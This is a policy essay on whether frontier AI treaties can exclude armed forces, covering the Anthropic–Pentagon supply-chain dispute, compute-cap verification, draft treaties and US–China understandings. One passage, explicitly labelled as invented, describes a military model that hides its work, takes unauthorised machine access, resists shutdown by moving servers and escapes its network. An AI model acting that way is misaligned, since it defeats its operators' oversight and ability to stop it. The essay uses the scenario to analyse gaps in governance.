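If no treaty limits what an army may do with a frontier model, a developer can still try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute that followed is the clearest case so far of a government refusing even its own supplier's limits on military use.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without restrictions from the company. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Dario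 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Amodei refused.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. No American company had received this designation before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's update *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

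Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. A judge in California suspended the designation under one law on 26 March, according to the company's brief in the Washington case, Anthropic (2026). In April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it heard the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

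The California case ended in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising officials, and had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures in that case because they punished speech protected by the US Constitution, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

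Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, in Washington, ruled the other way by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law before that court defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that Anthropic's safety restrictions could meet this definition. The company builds some of these restrictions into the model itself, and more than once they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

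The Pentagon was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In the view of the court's majority, it had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when soldiers needed it.

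The judges accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but considered its motives irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the ruling. They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other, narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate", next to words such as "sabotage", meant something deceptive, and an honest contract term did not qualify. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

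On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

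The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, but it did not claim to be above the law. A government could take that position and still accept limits from a treaty, since a treaty would change what counted as lawful. However, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the CCW a few months later. If governments agree to no new rules and companies may not add their own, "any lawful use" will mean any use that existing law allows.

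The ruling also gives developers that hope to sell to the Pentagon a commercial reason to train fewer restrictions into their models, or to make a separate version for the armed forces. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it teaches the model general principles such as respect for privacy. The majority treated restrictions built into the model as part of the evidence of risk.

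### Loss of control at a military site

Suppose the army runs its copy of the model on a closed network to plan supply routes and check software. Operators notice that the model has hidden some of its work and given itself access to machines it was not supposed to use. When they try to shut it down, it moves to another server. No weapon is involved and nobody has been hurt.

The army would want to know whether the fault came from its own settings or from the company's training. If training was the cause, civilian copies might behave the same way, and the hospitals and banks using them would need a warning. But nothing in the AI texts discussed here would require the army to tell the company or other governments. The UN Panel could study similar behaviour in the civilian copies but not the incident itself. The army also failed to switch the system off, an ability its country would have promised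 to maintain if it had endorsed the American declaration of 2023.

The company might not be able to help either. Anthropic told the Washington court that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for Claude, according to Bot Mutiny. Armies have good reason to prefer this, because a supplier that could stop a runaway system could also stop a military operation. But the people who know most about the model may then have to rely on the army to describe what has gone wrong.

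In the worst version of this episode, the model gets out of the closed network and into computers in another country. Officials there would see an intrusion from a foreign military site and could not easily tell whether it was an accident or an attack. In 1986, after Chernobyl, states agreed to notify one another quickly of nuclear accidents that might send radiation across a border, but there is no such agreement for AI.

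This example is invented, and the evidence for it comes from civilian models in company tests and laboratories. Armies may run their systems more cautiously than companies do, but outsiders cannot check, and the mandates that would let them ask exclude military sites.

### What existing law already covers

Some governments, including Russia at the CCW, argue that existing law already applies to all of these risks. If that law is enough, the lack of an AI mandate matters less than it appears to from the table.

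The argument that existing law already applies is strongest for planning and targeting. Even without a treaty on AI, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whether a person or a program drew up the list of targets. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires countries that have joined it to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined but carries out its own reviews. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, and lawyers disagree about whether planning software counts as a means of warfare.

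Human rights law covers more intelligence work than the AI treaty does. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The government could not have avoided that ruling by calling the programme a matter of national security. But the applicants brought their case in 2013, after a leak revealed the programme. Countries outside Europe also have no court with equally strong powers over their intelligence agencies.

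How international law treats a cyber operation depends heavily on the damage it causes. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force would cover an attack that caused destruction comparable to bombing. No treaty bans spying in general, so an agency that secretly reads a foreign ministry's files is much harder to challenge. One of the voluntary UN norms of 2015 is against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime, but it does not limit how capable an AI model an agency may have.

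The bans on biological and chemical weapons come closest to covering all six steps, because they apply to everyone and prohibit work according to its purpose. An army may not use a frontier model to develop a biological weapon, and a government must stop companies and private citizens on its territory from doing so. But the treaties do not require a company to find out whether its model could help with such a weapon. Testing for this before release currently depends largely on voluntary commitments and national or regional law.

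Existing law is weakest on training, internal use and loss of control. A state may owe compensation if its military system damages another country, but the injured country would first have to prove where the damage came from. The laws of war mostly apply once an armed conflict has begun, so most of them would not cover a peacetime accident on a closed network. Governments that rely on existing law are therefore right about much of what soldiers do with AI, but their case is weakest for the stages when someone could still correct the model.

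## Whether frontier AI can be negotiated with military uses left out

Existing law does little about training, internal use and loss of control, so governments that want rules on them will have to negotiate new ones. Leaving armed forces out would make the talks easier to start but could make the agreement worthless, depending mostly on what states agree to do. Two governments can warn each other about accidents in civilian AI systems without knowing what the other's army has, but they cannot rely on a limit on the size of training runs if neither knows how much computing power the other's army holds.

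### The argument that it cannot work

People who think military uses cannot stay out of the talks rely on four claims:

- States compete hardest over military advantage.
- A developer and its government can relabel the developer's work as defence.
- Inspectors have to stop at the gate of a military site.
- No state will therefore limit its own companies while a rival's army is free to do what the companies may not.

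There is plenty of evidence of rivalry, at least on the American side. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, regards China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). President Trump has resisted calls to slow development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

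None of these statements is specifically about weapons, and the record on military advantage is mixed. The United States and Russia resisted binding rules at the CCW conference in November 2026, and the Pentagon would not accept even one supplier's limits. Yet in the same month Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reportedly agreed on a principle for military AI. On that trip Trump also opposed global rules on AI in general, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Agreeing to a principle is a small commitment, but the American government still seems to guard its freedom to build powerful models at least as closely as its freedom to use them in war.

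No treaty in force limits frontier AI development, so nobody has yet relabelled a laboratory's work as military to escape one. Doing so would not be hard, because the same companies sell models to the public and to defence ministries, and a training run looks the same when an army pays for it. A defence contract might be enough if the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work. If it depends on who does the work, the army would have to take over the computers, which is slower and easier to notice. A company that depends on public sales would also lose something by relabelling, since selling the finished model to civilians would bring it back under the rules, but this would not deter a government that wanted the model only for itself.

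The claim about inspectors is true of only some treaties. The naval reactor provision lets a state take fuel out of the inspectors' sight, but chemical weapons inspectors do enter military sites. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases between 2011 and 2020 under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. Computers are harder to inspect, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how they work, but finding out what a computer is doing means looking at its data, its code or at least its network traffic. Armies will resist that kind of access much more than they resist a missile count.

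Whether a state will limit its companies while a rival's army is unrestricted depends on the kind of limit. The EU already regulates frontier developers, and China requires companies to have public chatbots assessed before release, although neither has any assurance about foreign armies. Those rules make companies test and document their models but do not stop them from building better ones. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that US government reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene. When Axios asked Bessent about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied that "they should slow down", leaving the decision to them. The same government seems very unlikely to hold its companies to a capability limit that the Chinese army could secretly exceed.

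### A forbidden run on exempt computers

An example shows how large the gap could be. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose states A and B each hold 100 units of computing power and agree that no training run may use more than 20. Inspectors may check how each state uses its civilian sites, which hold 70 units. Military sites hold the other 30 and are exempt.

Suppose State A wants to train a model with 25 units of compute, which is over the agreed limit. Inspectors would catch the run at a civilian site, but the exempt sites have room for 30 units. State B's inspectors would still report, truthfully, that every run they could see was within the limit. B can work out that A could do this, so it has a reason to start a forbidden run of its own even if A never does.

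One remedy is to cap exempt computing below 20 units. If A's army keeps 18 units, the largest run it can hide is one that the agreement allows anyway. Inspectors can check the other 82 of A's 100 units, and they don't need to know what the army does with its 18.

The other remedy is to count the exempt units without inspecting their use. The count alone would not stop A's run of 25 units, though B would learn from it that such a run was possible. To prevent the run, the agreement also needs a rule based on the count. It could treat all linked exempt units as working on a single run, so that 30 linked units would be a breach whatever the army said about them. A could comply by splitting them between two sites of 15 that have no fast connection to each other.

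| Arrangement | Exempt units | Largest run the army could hide | Can it exceed 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt and uncounted | 30 | 30 | Yes, and B may not know |
| Counted, with no further rule | 30 | 30 | Yes, but B knows |
| Counted and held below the limit | 18 | 18 | No |
| Counted as one run unless separated | 15 + 15 | 15 | No |

B might not have to enter a base to count the army's units. If it knows from chip sales that A has 100 units, and inspectors find 82 at civilian sites, the army has the other 18. But if B's estimate of the total could be wrong by five units either way, the army might have as many as 23, so a careful agreement would let A declare no more than 15.

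A developer can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer, so many proposals limit the total computation in a run rather than the number of chips in use. A run on 20 units for 100 days uses 2,000 unit-days. An army would reach that total in about 111 days with 18 units, or 200 days with 10, and could then exceed it. Under such a limit, keeping exempt computing small would delay a forbidden run but not prevent it.

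Better training methods also make the ceiling on exempt computing less effective. If they halve the computing needed each year, a model that takes 30 units today will take 15 next year, and the army with 18 units will be able to train it. The ceiling would have to fall as methods improved, and so would the limit for everyone else.

Real sites would also be harder to divide into military and civilian, because companies own most of the world's AI computing power and armies rent some of it. If a defence ministry rents part of a commercial data centre, negotiators have to decide whether that part counts as a military site. If it does, exempt computing could grow overnight from 18 to 30 units, even if all the chips stay where they are.

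### The argument that it can work

The best reason to think military uses can be left out of negotiations is that some rules apply before anyone has chosen a use. A chip leaving a factory is not yet civilian or military, and much the same is true of a general-purpose model during training. Governments could agree on how companies test such models, how they protect them from theft and how large a training run may be, without discussing how armies might later use them. Any model an army then bought would already have passed the tests.

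This argument is especially persuasive for models that anyone can download. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models of this kind can be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and lack guardrails. Once such a model is public, a treaty on military use could not keep it from armies or armed groups whose governments had not joined. A rule on what developers must do before publishing a model would affect all of these armies and groups.

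The argument's weakness is that it assumes armies will keep buying models from companies. A strict limit on civilian training would give a defence ministry a reason to buy chips and train its own. Rules that apply before a model is used therefore have to cover military purchases of chips, even if they exempt everything the military does with those chips.

Rival governments might also learn to check on each other through a civilian agreement. Argentina and Brazil did something similar with their nuclear programmes. Their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear plants in 1987, including one run by the Brazilian navy, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency that still inspects both programmes. But both countries were emerging from military rule and neither had a bomb, whereas the United States and China have far more to hide. Officials who have worked for ten years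 with a treaty that excludes military uses may also come to regard the exclusion as normal.

The risk of losing control of AI gives armies their own reason to cooperate, because a commander doesn't want a system that conceals its work or ignores an order to stop. Bessent said his talks with China covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups' use of AI for cyber and biological attacks. He thought the Chinese had become more worried after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's interpretation of Beijing's views, and he had an interest in presenting the talks as a success, but it is plausible because the accident hurt China.

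However, a shared danger is a better reason to talk than to accept limits. Each side may hope to gain a lead by taking slightly more risk than the other. Armies also often prefer to keep their accidents secret, from their own public as much as from foreigners.

The last argument for leaving the military out is political, since a text that includes it may never get signed and most people would rather have a partial agreement than none. The CCW outcome supports this, as does the fall in support for the REAIM documents when they became more specific. But leaving the military out has not been enough for the United States. It voted against the members of the UN's civilian scientific panel, and Trump's opposition to global AI rules extends beyond military ones. Negotiators could therefore give up military AI and still not win American support.

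On balance, governments can leave the military out of an agreement on testing, security or warnings and still get something useful, but a limit on computing or capability would have to count military hardware to be useful. Current proposals differ a good deal on this point.

| Design | Military sites | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous development by anyone | Covered | Governments would have to open their most secret work to checks |
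| Limit on computing, with military hardware counted | Counted, but their use stays secret | The count has to be accurate and the ceiling has to fall over time |
| Civilian treaty paired with a military one | Under the second treaty | The military treaty may never arrive |
| Understandings between two governments | Varies; often unstated | Nobody can check them |

### Draft treaties on advanced AI

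Researchers and campaigners have drafted several complete treaties on advanced AI, but no government has adopted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced through a limit on computing. It borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only the chemical treaty fully covers armed forces, so a computing limit that followed the NPT too closely would reproduce the gap in the worked example.

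The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, went further two years later. Article I of its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), commits each party not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "by any means". The article makes no exception for armed forces. An exception would contradict its reasoning, which is that nobody can be allowed to build such a system even once, whether deliberately or by accident.

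MIRI compares its draft agreement with the NPT and finds the NPT too weak for the purpose. In 1968 the nuclear powers promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Parties to MIRI's agreement would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent countries that had not joined from developing superintelligence. The draft allows some AI work that stays far from superintelligence, but only parties could do certain kinds, and only under international supervision.

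The agreement would limit the scale of training, and parties would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. MIRI envisages a coalition led by the United States and China and acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist. That understates the difficulty, because the American government rejects much milder global rules, and a treaty this strict would require both countries to let outsiders verify things they currently hide even from allies.

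The draft is consistent, though, because a military exemption makes no sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. Governments that insist on an exemption imply that they think the danger is smaller, or that they trust their own armies to handle it.

### Checking without entering the base

Research on verification has focused on what outsiders could learn about computers without seeing their owners' secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches for overseeing AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They are cautiously optimistic that states could eventually check compliance with a good deal of redundancy, but many of the technologies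 have yet to be built or tested against a government determined to cheat.

An army might not tolerate all of these methods. Most generals would see a chip feature that reports the chip's activity as a spying device, particularly if a rival's companies made the chip. A meter on the power supply reveals less, though it might still show when an operation was under way. Whistleblowers need no access agreement, but people who reveal secrets from a military laboratory usually face prison. The technical methods suit company data centres best, and verification depends more on counting as they get closer to a military site.

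Counting has a good precedent in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and checked each other by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Neither side had to explain its war plans. Missile silos stay in one place, and satellites could photograph them being dug. A large data centre is also visible because of its size and its demand for power and cooling, but satellite images cannot show how many advanced chips are inside or whose software they are running.

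The best place to start counting the most advanced chips is the factory, since few companies can make them. American export controls already create a partial record. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, and that China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. As they catch up, American sales records will cover a smaller share of China's computing power, and a reliable total would require China's own factories to disclose how many chips they make.

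The two governments are not discussing this. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of the September talks on AI incidents. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. Washington currently treats chips as a means of staying ahead, and a shared count based on them would mean telling China how many the American army has.

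### A civilian treaty paired with a military one

Governments could instead negotiate two treaties at once. The civilian treaty would allow thorough inspection of companies, and the military one would set a few simple limits that states could check from outside. In the worked example, inspectors would examine 82 units under the civilian treaty, and the military treaty would limit the army to 18.

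The nuclear system developed roughly this way, with international inspections of civilian material and separate American–Soviet agreements on missiles. But the nuclear powers also promised under the NPT to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and more than fifty years later many other states complain that they have not done so. If a civilian AI treaty takes effect first, the military treaty can easily remain a promise too.

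The civilian and military treaties would need to fit together in three ways. They would have to draw the same line between civilian and military sites, or some sites would fall under neither. A state moving chips or a model from one side to the other should have to report it, much as the naval reactor provision requires for uranium. And the treaties would have to be linked, so that a state could suspend its civilian commitments if a rival broke the military ones. The link is risky because a dispute over one army's computers could end both treaties. Without it, a government would have to keep limiting its companies even after learning that a rival's army had ignored the limits.

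The UN's dialogue on civilian AI and its planned one on military AI resemble such a pair of tracks, but neither can negotiate rules and they have no formal link. ABC News reported that Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament institute argued in October that concerns about AI's impact are "already transcending geopolitical blocs", citing the American alert proposal to China as an example. His institute's new forum could bring together people from both tracks, but governments would first have to want a shared boundary between the tracks. Even then, civilian intelligence agencies would fit neither one.

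### American and Chinese understandings

The United States and China have avoided the question of scope by making short political statements. The best known dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for people to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

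The nuclear statement is openly about military AI, unlike the treaties and UN resolutions that leave it out. The two countries could agree to it because it required so little of them. Neither was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither had to disclose anything. The statement also doesn't cover the software used to warn a president of an incoming attack. Geiss warned in October that the "margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear field. Few people would be reassured that a president still controls the decision if there are only four minutes to act on a computer's assessment.

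The statement remains a political commitment with no means of checking it. Outsiders could hardly verify it anyway, because they would have to examine each country's launch systems.

The AI alert system proposed in September 2026 sounded civilian but had a security purpose. After talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and on 26 September both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange planned for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official texts side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text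 uses "AI".

Neither passage limits the channel to civilian incidents or mentions armies. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, at the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. So if a model escaped from an army's closed network, officials would have to choose between the AI channel and the military one, and might reasonably wait for their defence ministry to decide. A delay of a few hours could matter a great deal if the other country had already noticed the intrusion.

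By mid-November little of the channel had been put into practice. Public statements did not specify who would staff it, what kind of incident would require an alert or what either side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange either. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could impede even that.

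Another problem, which better criteria would not solve, is that one side may refuse to use a communication channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused to take a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had a telephone link for such occasions.

The dialogue is meant to cover more than alerts. Bessent wanted the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He also added human authority over important decisions to the American agenda. China's public summary listed neither subject. The arrangement doesn't commit either government to slowing development, which is probably why both could accept it so quickly.

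The newest understanding covers military AI and goes further than the one on nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

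Bessent's wording is ambiguous, as one of his sentences covers "any military decisions" and another only "major military actions". If a general ordered an attack by a swarm of drones that picked its own targets during the battle, the attack might breach the broader version but comply with the narrower one. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves a hundred targets in two minutes is involved. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. On the day Bessent described the agreement, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

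These understandings are vague, but they show that the two leading AI powers will discuss military AI with each other even though they refuse to do so in larger forums, and that they do not always insist on separating it from civilian AI. So far, they have agreed on which decisions people should make and when to call each other, but not on what either country may build. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

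### The Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom wants to bring frontier AI before the G20, the group of large economies whose presidency it takes over in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement known as the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
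- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

The announcement neither includes nor excludes military AI. Burnham's central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", has no exception, so taken literally it would apply to an army's models. The guardrails seem to be written more for companies. They would make "developers" responsible for incident reports and independent checks, and that term could cover a defence ministry that trains its own model but probably not one that buys a model. Governments that want to exempt their armies could also cite the announcement's emphasis on science and medicine.

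Burnham had a security reason for raising the subject. He thought attackers had probably used AI against Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and saw no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, a warning that applies to any powerful model, whoever runs it.

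Leaving open whether the compact covers military uses is sensible at this stage. A military exclusion in the first announcement would have been very difficult to remove later, while an express promise to cover armies might have prevented talks from starting. The Bletchley Declaration also left this open, but it imposed no duties, so nobody had to settle what it covered. If the compact does require incident reports and outside checks, governments will ask whether their armed forces have to comply, and they will most likely copy an exclusion from an earlier text.

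The British government could seek less than full coverage by asking G20 members to report serious loss of control in any general-purpose model, including copies used by their militaries. Members could still withhold what the military was using the model for. This would resemble the naval reactor provision, and it would also give the American–Chinese channel a definition of the incidents it is supposed to handle.

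Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Xi has called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but Trump's objection to global rules applies to the compact as much as to any treaty, whether or not it covers military uses. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. If those standards define a "developer" or an "incident", they will give the first real indication of whether the compact could apply to an army.
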